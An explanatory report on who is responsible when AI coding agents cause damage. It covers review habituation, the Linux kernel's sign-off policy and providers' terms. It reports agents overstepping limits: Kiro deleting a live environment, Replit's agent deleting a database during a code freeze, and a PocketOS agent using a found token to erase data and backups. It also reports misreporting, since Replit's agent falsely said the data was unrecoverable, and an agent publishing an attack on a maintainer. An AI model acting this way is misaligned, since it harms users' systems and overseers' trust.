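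Reviewing the results is the last safeguard, and it can become habitual too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of pull requests written by agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The change followed each reviewer's experience rather than the calendar, which is evidence against the explanation that the agents' work improved. In the same projects, approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period. An easier workload is also an unlikely explanation, because the agents' pull requests didn't get smaller. Replacing a hundred prompts with one final review therefore helps only if the reviewer reads the changes.

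### Can people who delegate still judge the code?

Reading the result also helps little if the reader can't tell whether it is right. In a trial for Anthropic, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin tested how AI assistance affects that ability (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). They had 52 developers complete two short tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Half could consult a chat assistant that saw their code and could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI.

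The developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without, according to Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026). The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer needs most. Shen and Tamkin suspect that the developers without AI learned from their mistakes. They ran into a median of three errors each, compared with one in the AI group, and had to resolve them alone.

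How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal:

| How they used it | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the writing | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
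| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

The two people in the last row also delegated the writing, but they questioned the code afterwards and got the best scores. Nobody assigned people to these groups, though, so the most curious developers may have both asked more and learned more. Some of the groups are also tiny, and the trial covered only one hour with an unfamiliar library. It did not test whether an engineer with 20 years' experience loses the ability to judge code in a language they know well.

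Shen and Tamkin used a chat assistant and expected agents to have a stronger effect. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) later tested an agent by asking 54 computer science students to build a small web game, either with an agent that edited their files or with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. Both tools used the same model. Students with the agent built more accurate games faster, but did much worse on questions about their own code. When both groups then had to extend their games using only the chatbot, the agent users had no clear advantage, even though they started from better code. The chatbot was deliberately unhelpful, so the study mostly compares delegating the code with writing it. An ordinary chat assistant might have produced a smaller difference.

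Students' understanding also varied with how they approved the agent's edits. Those who let edits through by typing their next request averaged 62% on the comprehension questions, while those who accepted changes one file at a time averaged 78%. These groups had only six and seven students, and the file-by-file group already knew more about web programming. Yet even that group scored below the average for students who had written the code themselves. An approver who reads each change supervises more than one who doesn't, but may not learn enough from reading to notice what is missing. For example, someone who has never worked out the century rule for leap years is unlikely to ask why none of the agent's tests covers 2100.

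## The Amazon Kiro outage: user error or agent error?

In December 2025, a customer-facing program from Amazon's cloud computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), stopped working in part of China. Two months later, the Financial Times reported that an Amazon coding agent called Kiro had deleted the system the program ran on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error.

Amazon makes Kiro and sells it by subscription. Amazon's own engineers were using Kiro, and Amazon owned the system that failed, so it had to repair the damage whether the error was the user's or the agent's. The argument was therefore mostly about how to describe the agent's part in the outage.

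### What Amazon accepts and what it disputes

The program was AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track and manage their AWS spending. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four unnamed people told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro make some changes in mid-December, and that it had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment".

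An environment is the set of servers, databases and settings that a program runs in. Rebuilding a test environment from scratch can be a sensible way to repair it, because this clears faults that nobody can find. But customers can't use a production (live) environment until the rebuild is finished. An agent asked to fix the leap-year bug would do something similar if it deleted the whole billing system and installed a fresh copy.

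Amazon disputes less of this account than its tone suggests:

| What the Financial Times reported | How Amazon responded |
|---|---|
| Cost Explorer went down in December | Agrees, and adds that this affected one of its two regions in mainland China |
| The interruption lasted 13 hours | Calls it "brief" but gives no length |
| Engineers were using Kiro | Agrees, but calls the involvement of AI a coincidence |
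| Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | Neither confirms nor denies it in its public statement |
| The engineers did not need a second person's approval | Gives no direct answer, but has since made peer review mandatory |
| Kiro caused the outage | Denies it, and blames misconfigured access controls |
| Another assistant, Amazon Q Developer, played a part in a second outage | Denies that any second event affected AWS |

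Amazon had earlier said only that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Both replies could be true if the incident happened in another part of the company.

The outage was small. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption, and that its storage, computing and database services kept running. It circulated its postmortem only internally, so outsiders can't check what Kiro was supposed to fix or what the engineers saw before the deletion.

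### Amazon's argument

Amazon's main point is that someone had misconfigured a role, which gave the engineer "broader permissions than expected". In AWS, a role is a named set of permissions that a person or program can take on. With the right role, AWS would have blocked the deletion of the environment, whether Kiro or a person requested it.

Amazon also points out that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default, and that users decide which actions it may take without asking. So a person gave up a chance to stop the deletion, either because the engineer approved it at a prompt or because someone had allowed Kiro to proceed without one. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the latter.

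That is a fair criticism of the person, but a default approval prompt does little to protect a live system. Most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, and many Claude Code sessions used to start with no prompts. Kiro's users may be more careful, but a company can't safely assume they are.

Finally, Amazon argues that the same problem could have occurred with "any developer tool (AI powered or not) or manual action". This is true of the misconfigured role, which would have given too much power to anyone or anything that used it. But the role didn't delete the environment, and an ordinary script would have done so only if somebody had written that step into it. A person working by hand could have made the same bad choice as Kiro, but most people would call that choice a mistake, even if they also blamed the permissions. Amazon's comparison with manual action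 therefore treats Kiro like an engineer who chose badly, which is an unusual way to treat a tool.

According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software for an earlier, much larger AWS outage, which disrupted Snapchat, Venmo and Amazon's own Alexa for 15 hours in October 2025. A bug is easier to identify as the cause because engineers can compare what the software did with what its designers intended. Nobody had specified in advance how Kiro should repair Cost Explorer, so although deleting the environment was a bad choice, it is hard to prove that it was a malfunction.

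### What would have prevented the outage

Narrower permissions would almost certainly have prevented the outage. Setting them would have taken some care, since an agent that repairs an environment must be able to change it, but AWS can allow changes while blocking deletion. This limit works even if the model makes a terrible choice and the user isn't watching.

The Financial Times reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions. This is a natural policy for anyone who thinks of an agent as a tool, since tools don't normally have permissions of their own. But a senior engineer may need to delete an environment once a year, while an agent doing a routine repair doesn't need that ability. The permissions could therefore have been too broad for Kiro even if they had been right for the engineer.

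A second reviewer would probably have helped too. AWS normally required another person to approve such changes, according to the Financial Times, but the engineers in both reported incidents did not need approval. A colleague would surely have questioned a request to delete a live system, but only if they saw that request. Someone who had only agreed to let Kiro fix Cost Explorer would not have known how it would do so. Reviewers can also become lax, as *Habituation at the Gate* found.

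The outage would also not have happened if Kiro had chosen a smaller repair. The role would still have been too broad, but perhaps nobody would have noticed. So the agent's choice counts as a cause even if Amazon is right about the permissions.

On the reported facts, the outage happened because the role allowed the deletion, nobody was there to stop it, and the agent chose it. "User error" and "agent error" each describe part of this. Similarly, a customer who gives a carpenter free access to a house may have been careless, but if the carpenter tears out a sound staircase, that was still the carpenter's choice.

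Amazon has good reason to fix permissions first, because it can enforce them but can't guarantee what a model will do. That doesn't make permissions the only cause of the outage. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. If they aren't, that is a reason to keep using the tools, but a low overall rate of mistakes doesn't show whether Kiro made this one.

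### Is the engineer a "moral crumple zone"?

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the water level in the reactor. The operators wrongly concluded from the readings they had that there was too much water, so they switched off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, and the operators had made things worse. But managers had known for weeks about the clogged filters that started the trouble, and engineers had designed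 a control room that hid the problem. Elish points out that "human error" in such reports usually means the operator's error and leaves out the designers'.

Amazon's use of "user error" fits this pattern. It directs attention to the engineer and away from Kiro, which Amazon sells. It also leaves out the other people at Amazon who contributed by deciding that agents should have their operators' permissions or by allowing the engineers to proceed without a second approval. Engadget reports that Amazon's leaders had also set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro and were tracking it closely. No evidence connects that goal to this outage, but it would have given engineers a reason to hand Kiro a job they might otherwise have done themselves.

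In other ways, the idea fits poorly. The Three Mile Island operators had to act quickly on bad information, while an engineer using Kiro could have kept the prompts on or made the repair by hand. Amazon also blamed its access controls, which are partly the company's responsibility, and didn't single out an individual in its statement. The press blamed the operators in headlines about Three Mile Island, but it mostly took the other side after the Kiro outage. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) lists a headline in which The Verge accuses Amazon of blaming human employees for an agent's mistake.

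Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses when technicians typed commands quickly. Investigators traced the fault to the software and had assigned responsibility to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became widely known. The machine had plainly failed to do what its makers intended. An agent's failures are rarely so clear. If an agent is told to fix a problem by any permitted means it chooses, nearly any permitted action can pass as normal operation, and the user who granted the permission is the obvious person to blame.

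How well "user error" fits depends largely on whether the engineer knew that the role allowed Kiro to delete the environment. The phrase "broader permissions than expected" suggests that somebody at Amazon didn't know. If the engineer didn't know, they had less control than "user error" implies. If they knew and let Kiro run on a live system anyway, they were careless.

### The safeguards, and the outages of March 2026

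After the December outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to production systems and gave staff more training. The Decoder considers this hard to reconcile with Amazon's claim that the problem was simply user error. The two are compatible, because companies often add checks to catch human mistakes, and peer review catches both human and agent mistakes. But the new rule does suggest that Amazon came to see the lack of a second reviewer as a weakness in its procedures.

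The argument resumed in March 2026, this time over Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four serious incidents in one week, including a six-hour failure that prevented customers from checking out or seeing prices. A document for an internal meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025, but someone removed that line before the meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site.

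The Financial Times also reported that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied this (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). In a public statement, Amazon said only one of the incidents had involved AI tools, none had involved AI-written code, and AWS was not involved. It added that the Financial Times had already corrected some of its claims.

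The two sides were partly talking about different things. Amazon's denial covers incidents from a single week, while the deleted line referred to a pattern over several months. The denial about AI-written code also doesn't rule out an agent's involvement, since an agent can take down a system with one command without changing the program's code. But a line in a draft isn't the result of an investigation, and Amazon may have removed it because it was wrong.

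In the one incident that Amazon links to AI, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", arguing that its systems let a user error spread further than it should have. Amazon is right that one mistake shouldn't disable a shop of that size. But the engineer made the mistake by following the tool's advice, so "unrelated" goes too far.

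"User error" is still a better description here than it was for Kiro. The assistant gave advice, as a chat assistant does, and the engineer had to believe it and act on it. An engineer who follows an outdated manual also makes an error, and the company shares the blame for not updating the manual. With Kiro, no one had to act on the agent's advice, because the agent acted itself.

Amazon's peer review rule will work only if reviewers read what they approve. *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites an anonymous Amazon engineer who said that people were coming to rely on AI so heavily that they had stopped reviewing code altogether. One engineer's account can't show what happens across a company of Amazon's size, but it is consistent with the evidence on how people answer permission prompts.

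### Replit: a provider that blamed its own product

Replit, which lets people build and run programs in a web browser, faced similar questions in July 2025, this time over an outside customer's use of its agent. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was using the agent to build an app. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's production database, which held records on 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, according to SaaStr.

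Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing is supposed to change, and had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The agent then told him the data could not be recovered. Fortune (2025) reported that this was wrong and that Lemkin restored the data himself.

Several reports repeated the agent's own explanation that it had "panicked" on seeing empty database results. Models produce plausible explanations when asked about their actions, so this isn't good evidence of the cause. SaaStr identifies a more concrete problem. Replit kept test and live data in the same database, so a command that might have been harmless on test data destroyed real records. SaaStr wonders whether it was at fault for never imagining that the two kinds of data shared a database.

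In his complaint, Lemkin treated Replit as both a tool and a service. He wrote that he understood it to be "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but in the same post objected that it "ignores all orders". People don't give orders to ordinary tools, but Lemkin expected the agent to obey him as an employee or contractor would.

Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data, and started work on a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing anything.

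Masad thus accepted that Replit should have made the deletion impossible, whatever the agent did, but he did not promise to cover a customer's losses. A refund returns the price of the product, while providers' contracts generally leave the risk of lost data with the user.

The main change is still in place. Replit's *Development and production databases* states that the agent can read a live database but can't modify it. Changes the agent makes to the test database's structure reach the live one only when the user publishes the app and approves them. SaaStr noted at the time that none of Replit's measures truly enforced a code freeze. An agent might still ignore an instruction to stop, but it can no longer destroy live records when it does.

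At both Amazon and Replit, an agent had more power over a live system than it should have had. Amazon called this user error, whereas Replit treated it as a failure of its product. The difference is partly justified, because Lemkin didn't know that Replit had combined the databases, while somebody at Amazon had set up the role. But Amazon also employed that person, and it could have limited Kiro's access before the outage, as Replit limited its own agent's access after its incident.

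### PocketOS: a deletion with four possible culprits

A case from April 2026 involved more companies. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The agent sent a single request to Railway, which hosted the data, that deleted PocketOS's production database and the backups stored with it, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the disruption lasted 30 hours. Railway eventually recovered the data.

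Jeremy Crane, the founder of PocketOS, blamed Cursor, Claude and Railway. Baba Aissa (2026) reports in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* ("It's entirely this guy's fault") that many people online blamed Crane.

Some users also blame themselves. A month earlier, Nolan had described how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer using Claude Code, lost a live database holding years of course data. A setup mistake on a new laptop had left the software unable to identify what was safe to delete. Grigorev recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both make and carry out the changes.

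Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion, by Abdelwahab, describes a fault on Railway's side. Customers who deleted data through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it. Its API, the channel through which other programs send requests, deleted data immediately, with no way to undo it. The agent found a long-lived access token (a credential that works like a password) on disk and used it to send the deletion request through the API. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API, and Tom's Hardware read its explanation as an apparent admission of some responsibility.

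Railway had built the API for scripts, which carry out steps that a person has chosen in advance. Immediate deletion is a reasonable design for scripts, because the person has already had a chance to think about it. The agent had the same access as a script, but it chose the deletion while running. Amazon overlooks the same difference when it compares Kiro to "any developer tool".

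## The Linux kernel's rule: the person who signs is responsible

Linux kernel developers try to settle who is responsible for a change before it does any damage, whereas the arguments over Kiro, Replit and PocketOS began after an agent had done damage. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, which runs most web servers and, as part of Android, most phones. Anyone can propose a change and may use AI to write it, but a person has to sign the change and take responsibility for it.

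### How a patch gets into the kernel

A developer proposes a change to the kernel, called a patch, by emailing it to the people who maintain that part of the code, such as networking or documentation, and to a public mailing list where others can comment. A maintainer who accepts the patch adds it to their own copy of the code and later passes it on in a batch with many others. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and has the final say, merges the batches into the official version. The networking batch for Linux 7.3 alone contained about 1,400 commits, according to the kernel's change log, so Torvalds has to rely on the people who handled them first.

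The sign-off shows who those people were. Torvalds introduced it to keep track of patches that pass through "several layers of maintainers", as Torvalds explained in *Start documenting the sign-off procedure in SubmittingPatches*. Suppose Ana uses an AI assistant to correct a leap-year mistake in the kernel, and Ben is the maintainer who accepts her patch. The description of the change might end like this (real sign-offs also give an email address):

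```
calendar: give February 29 days in leap years

Assisted-by: LLM
Signed-off-by: Ana Developer
Signed-off-by: Ben Maintainer
```

By signing, Ana certifies a short statement called the Developer's Certificate of Origin. Other projects use it too, and the copies kept by Android and by OfflineIMAP, an email program, set out three ways to qualify:

- She created the patch, at least in part, and has the right to submit it under the project's open-source licence.
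- She based it on earlier open-source work whose licence lets her submit it.
- Someone who had certified one of these things gave it to her, and she has not changed it.

The person who signs also accepts that the project will keep a public record of her contribution indefinitely. The certificate does not cover quality, so she could truthfully sign a patch that doesn't work.

Code from an agent doesn't fit these options well. The third doesn't apply because an agent can't certify anything. When Ana types one sentence and the agent writes the whole patch, the first option applies only if directing the agent counts as creating part of the patch. This is easy to accept if the agent is her tool, but harder if it did the job for her.

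### What the 2026 policy requires

In 2025 Sasha Levin, a kernel developer, proposed adding configuration files for coding assistants to the kernel. Vlastimil Babka, another developer, called this premature and wanted rules for humans first. According to the Linux news site LWN, Babka feared people would conclude that the files left developers with nothing more to worry about.

At their summit late that year, maintainers agreed that a human would be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions would be unwelcome, and that developers would disclose their use of AI, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The Linux kernel's *History log of /linux/Documentation/process/coding-assistants.rst* shows that Levin submitted a written policy on 23 December 2025 and Torvalds merged it on 10 February 2026. The policy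 shipped with Linux 7.0 in April.

The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because "only humans can legally certify" the Developer Certificate of Origin. The person submitting the patch must review all the AI-generated code, check that it meets the licensing rules, sign it and take full responsibility for it. They should also disclose the AI's help in an Assisted-by line. The first version of the policy asked for the agent's name and the model version.

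When Ana signs, she therefore confirms everything in the certificate and also that she has reviewed the code. The policy settles the last two of the five questions from the billing bug by requiring the person who submits the work to check it first and take responsibility for it. It leaves open who decides what to do, who chooses the method and who carries it out. Ana could write every line herself and use AI only to look for mistakes, or she could give an agent a bug report and let it write the fix while she is away.

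"Full responsibility" here mainly means responsibility to the project. If the patch breaks something, other developers will expect Ana to explain the problem and help fix it, and they may trust her less next time. Contracts and the law determine who would have to compensate a company whose servers failed.

Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, has used AI in a way that fits the policy well. It helped him with fuzzing, which means feeding a program malformed input to see whether it fails. It's FOSS reports that he submitted fixes for the problems he found and told reviewers to verify everything independently.

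A later addition to the policy gives assistants a procedure for finding and fixing bugs. They must try to reproduce any bug that isn't trivial, write a fix, test it and state what they could not test. They must then leave the result for a person to review, because "the assistant must never send anything itself". Levin had written the original document partly so that assistants could read and follow its instructions. Developers don't normally give a tool a list of duties, such as reporting what it could not test, so the procedure reads more like instructions to a junior colleague whose work someone else will submit.

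### "Just a tool"

Torvalds wanted the kernel's documentation to treat AI as an ordinary tool. In January 2026, Lorenzo Stoakes argued on the mailing list that this would amount to claiming the kernel was immune to "AI slop", the developers' term for careless AI-generated patches. Torvalds (2026) replied that people who send slop won't label it, so a labelling rule can't stop them. He "strongly" wanted the "just a tool" statement so that the documentation would not take sides between those who think AI will ruin software and those who think it will revolutionise it.

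Torvalds has a point about labels, but AI may still differ from earlier tools in ways that matter to maintainers. He also calls AI a "tool" largely for diplomatic reasons, because the word lets developers who disagree about AI work under one set of rules, whether or not it accurately describes what an agent does.

He was blunter in July, during an argument about Sashiko, an AI system that reviews kernel patches. "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use," he wrote in an email reproduced in Windows Central's *Linux is not a "social warrior project," says its creator Linus Torvalds*. He said anyone who objected could make their own version of Linux or walk away. But he also wrote that AI could be a painful tool for maintainers and that the task was to make it help them.

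Torvalds has described his own use of an agent differently. Days after the January exchange, he wrote that he had begun a small Python program for a hobby project by searching the web and copying what he found. Then, in a passage Willison quotes, he said he "cut out the middle-man -- me" and had Google's Antigravity do it. By the carpenter test, that is a service, because Torvalds wanted a program that displayed audio samples, knew little Python, and let the agent write it. He could still have taken responsibility for the result.

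The kernel's rule makes the signer responsible for the code however it was produced, so it would work equally well if everyone agreed that agents provide a service. A firm that builds houses can likewise take full responsibility for a staircase it hired a carpenter to make.

The companion document, the *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, puts chatbots and coding assistants in the same category as Coccinelle, a program that finds a pattern in code and changes it wherever it occurs. Dave Hansen, who wrote the guidelines, said they contained "no new or unique rules". A developer who uses Coccinelle should supply the script, and one who generates most of a patch from a few prompts should supply the prompts.

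A reviewer can read a Coccinelle script to work out what it will change, and run it again to check. A prompt such as "fix the leap-year bug", by contrast, doesn't determine the patch, and a second run might produce a different one. The prompt shows the reviewer what Ana asked for, but the reviewer still has to read all the code.

### The July dispute over naming the model

By summer, some maintainers had tired of the Assisted-by line. Jori Koolstra had followed the policy by naming a model in some clean-up commits, which Koolstra says set off the dispute. On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner, a maintainer, complained that the kernel's history was turning into free advertising for AI companies. Brauner would have preferred to abolish disclosure, but proposed as a compromise that the line read only "Assisted-by: LLM" (large language model).

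Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the documentation, recalled two reasons for naming the model. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model over copyright, or if one turned out to produce a certain kind of security flaw. Corbet would not guess whether either would ever prove useful. He counted 706 commits with the line in the first test version of Linux 7.2, about 5% of the total, and thought many people were ignoring the rule. He thought the project should enforce it or drop it. In a later message, he attributed much of the problem to ignorance.

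Jeff Layton then proposed dropping the line, arguing that the data was incomplete and nobody had a clear use for it. Kroah-Hartman objected because he reviews a patch differently if a model helped to write it. He didn't care what the line said as long as it stayed.

Babka thought the rule unenforceable because a developer can deny having used AI and nobody can prove otherwise, so only honest people attract extra suspicion. Krzysztof Kozlowski agreed, and said that he either trusted a person or didn't, whatever tool they used. Stoakes answered that some information was better than none. He said the line gave him an easy way to raise the subject, and that he had got an unpleasant reaction in one blatant case where he suspected undisclosed AI use.

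Both sides were partly right. The line is a poor way to catch people who hide their use of AI, and a low count of tagged commits is weak evidence that the kernel contains little AI-written code. But the line can help a reviewer decide how to read an honest contributor's patch.

For that purpose, what the model did matters more than its name. Under one proposal, developers would have added a short note about this, and the examples ranged from "translate commit message" to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Brauner doubted that anyone would enforce this consistently and suggested letting each part of the kernel set its own rules. David Hildenbrand later drafted a version that required disclosure only when AI had generated a significant part of the code, comments or description. In those cases, developers would also have had to say how they had used it, which would have recorded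 much or all of the difference between a completion and an agent's patch.

The developers settled for less. On 22 July, Corbet circulated Brauner's compromise and asked whether it had consensus. He mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting Assisted-by lines before accepting patches, which seemed to undermine the whole policy. He asked whether the new wording would stop this. The new wording might satisfy a maintainer who objected to the advertising, but not one who considered the line useless.

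Torvalds merged the change on 20 August for Linux 7.3, in a batch that Corbet said included a "(hopefully) consensus change". Contributors must still disclose the use of AI in their patches, but the disclosure line no longer identifies the model. Developers therefore can't use it to find code from a model that later proves legally or technically suspect, which was the original reason for asking for the model's name.

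### Projects that distinguish between uses

The kernel's rules assign responsibility the same way for every use of AI, but disclosure and scrutiny depend on the use. The companion guidelines exempt spelling corrections, the completion of names, and "trivial pattern completion" from disclosure, but they cover a new function written by a chatbot. Under the guidelines, developers should also expect extra scrutiny in proportion to how much of a contribution they generated automatically.

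The Ghostty project, which develops a terminal program, drew a similar line in 2025 when it began requiring contributors to disclose AI help but exempted trivial completion of single keywords or short phrases. The exemption is practical because programmers may accept hundreds of these completions a day, and a reviewer would learn nothing from a list of them. But it depends on the size of the suggestion, not the interface. A programmer who accepted a whole function from a completion feature, as Copilot's can supply, would have to disclose it even if they only pressed Tab.

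The policy of LLVM, a collection of software for building compilers, focuses more on who acts. Contributors may use any tools they like, and may even have an agent write an entire patch, but a human must read and review the output before asking anyone else to look at it. The project bars agents from acting in its online spaces without human approval, for example by opening pull requests or posting comments, even a single correct sentence.

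LLVM's rule, unlike Ghostty's exemption, addresses the demand on maintainers' time. A submission of any length takes time to read, and an agent can create that work for strangers without anyone deciding to ask for it. The kernel's later instruction that an assistant must never send anything itself brings its policy close to LLVM's on this point.

Gentoo, a version of Linux that users typically compile themselves, bans all AI-generated contributions. Its council adopted the ban in 2024, citing copyright risk, code quality and ethical concerns, according to It's FOSS. Better models and careful review can weaken the objection about quality, but they don't remove doubts about the legal status of a model's training data, and a reviewer usually can't tell by reading a function whether it closely copies someone else's. Ethical objections to how companies build or run the models apply as much to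 autocomplete as to agents.

NetBSD, another operating system, presumes that code from a language model is "tainted" and requires contributors to get written approval from the core developers before adding any. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process* also lists Ghostty and the data-transfer program curl among the projects that have restricted or banned AI contributions.

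A ban is no easier to enforce than a disclosure rule, since both depend on people admitting they used AI. But it spares honest contributors and reviewers from working out how much AI is too much. However, Gentoo's ban also turns away good patches from people who have checked them thoroughly.

### An agent whose operator nobody knew

All these rules rely on a person taking responsibility for the code. In February 2026, an agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request because the project had reserved the task for human newcomers. The agent then published a blog post attacking Shambaugh by name and accusing him of prejudice. At the time, nobody but its operator knew who was running the agent.

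Under the kernel's rule, an agent can't sign, so without a human signature the maintainers would have rejected the patch, as Shambaugh did, however good the code was. Requiring a signature gives a project a simple reason to refuse work that nobody will answer for.

The rule would not have helped with the blog post. The agent did not need a maintainer's approval to publish it and was no longer asking the project to accept anything. Shambaugh needed to reach the person who could switch the agent off, but the rule identifies only people who choose to sign. Even a signature might not have helped, because a Signed-off-by line is ordinary text. An agent could add one with an invented name, against the rules, and a maintainer might not notice. Torvalds said the kernel's documentation is for good actors, and the same is true of this rule.

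Someone later claimed anonymously to be the operator and said they had neither told the agent to write the post nor read it first. Outsiders can't check this, and the operator had an obvious reason to say it. If it is true, the agent chose both to attack Shambaugh and how to do it, so calling it a tool leaves out most of what happened. The operator would still be responsible for letting an agent publish unsupervised under its own name, just as a dog's owner is responsible for a bite they didn't order.

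### What a signature secures

Someone who signs an ordinary patch states that they had the right to submit it and gives maintainers a person to question about the code. They also put their reputation at stake. Regular contributors have good reason to be careful because they want maintainers to accept their next patch too, while someone who sends one patch and disappears has less reason.

Maintainers have a harder time establishing whether the signer understands the code. Under the companion guidelines, contributors should submit only what they understand and can defend, and maintainers may ask for an explanation. Asking used to be a fairly good test, because someone who didn't understand a patch would struggle to answer detailed questions about it. Now that person can paste the questions into a chat assistant and send back the answers.

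The problem is older than AI. Laurent Pinchart recalled experienced developers who said they got their code merged by doing "whatever the reviewer asks" without really trying to understand. He thought reviewers were right to be wary when such people used models to write code, but their signatures had been as valid as anyone else's before they used models.

AI makes the problem worse because it can write patches faster than a person can understand them. If Ana takes an hour to understand a patch and her agent can write ten in that time, she can keep up only by reading most of them badly. Under the rule, she is still responsible for every patch she signs. The study of pull requests also showed that reviewers tend to approve agents' work more readily with practice, so she may read the tenth patch less carefully than the first.

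Kernel maintainers already report this pressure. Drew DeVault, a programmer, counted just over 1,200 commits with an Assisted-by line between September 2025 and late July 2026 (*AI in Linux*, 2026). The 706 that Corbet found in a single test version would make up more than half of them. The true number of AI-assisted patches is probably much higher. In August, Jakub Kicinski, who helps maintain the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 patches he and a colleague had merged for new development (roughly 215 to 325) seemed to be low-priority fixes and clean-ups driven by AI. His estimate is a rough impression of one part of the kernel, so it isn't directly comparable with Corbet's 5%, but it is much higher.

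"We are completely overwhelmed, of course," Kicinski wrote in the same message. Many of the bugs are real. The networking code has always mishandled some rare events, and language models now find the faults faster than people can deal with them. In April, Kicinski had already sent Torvalds a batch of changes deleting old code, including support for amateur radio, because code without a dedicated owner was too great a burden in what he called the "LLM-pocalypse". The maintainers needed somebody to look after such code permanently, as well as a signature from whoever fixed it.

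They have also turned to AI to help review patches. Meta provided money and access so that several leading models could review every networking patch, which removes some of the errors that other models introduce. For the next release, Kicinski expected to give models more of the routine work, such as editing commit messages and perhaps applying patches that trusted people had already reviewed. One model could then write a patch, several others could check it, and another could add it to the networking code with two people's names on it. How far anyone could rely on those names would depend on whether the two people had read the patch.

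## Providers' terms: the user carries the risk

The kernel's sign-off does not settle who pays for damage. Providers of coding assistants try to settle this in the terms customers accept when they open an account, and those terms mostly put the cost on the customer.

### Fourteen documents from nine providers

*Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) compares 14 sets of terms and policies from nine providers, including OpenAI, GitHub, Anthropic, Google, Cursor and Replit. Treude started from Lau and Guo's list of 90 assistants, checked it against industry summaries for widely used products, and kept those whose terms were public. Two researchers independently read the documents and sorted the clauses by subject: who owns the output, who is responsible for it, what the provider may do with customers' data, and whether the wording allows for delegated work. They discussed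 unclear clauses until they agreed.

Providers' terms repeatedly give users whatever rights the provider has in the output and make users responsible for whether it is correct and lawful. If an assistant writes an oversimplified leap-year rule into a company's billing program, the company gets those rights in the code and is responsible for the error.

Treude calls these findings preliminary, and the sample is uneven. For Amazon, it contains only a 2023 service-level agreement, which the paper never quotes. For Anthropic, it includes the terms for individuals but not those for businesses. Providers also revise their terms often. Cursor's have changed since Treude last checked them in February 2026. The product was also renamed Grok Build in November (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*).

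### From outputs to actions

OpenAI's terms for individuals, as Treude quotes them, require users to evaluate output for accuracy, "including using human review as appropriate". OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement made customers "solely responsible" for all use of the output. These duties suit completion and chat, because a programmer can examine the code before using it.

An agent may act before anyone has checked its output, and some providers now have separate clauses for this. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) define "Actions" as things the service does on the user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems, and make the user responsible for all of them. Anthropic warns that actions may not "operate as you intended" and tells users not to rely on them without independently confirming their accuracy, though checking an irreversible action afterwards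 is too late to prevent harm.

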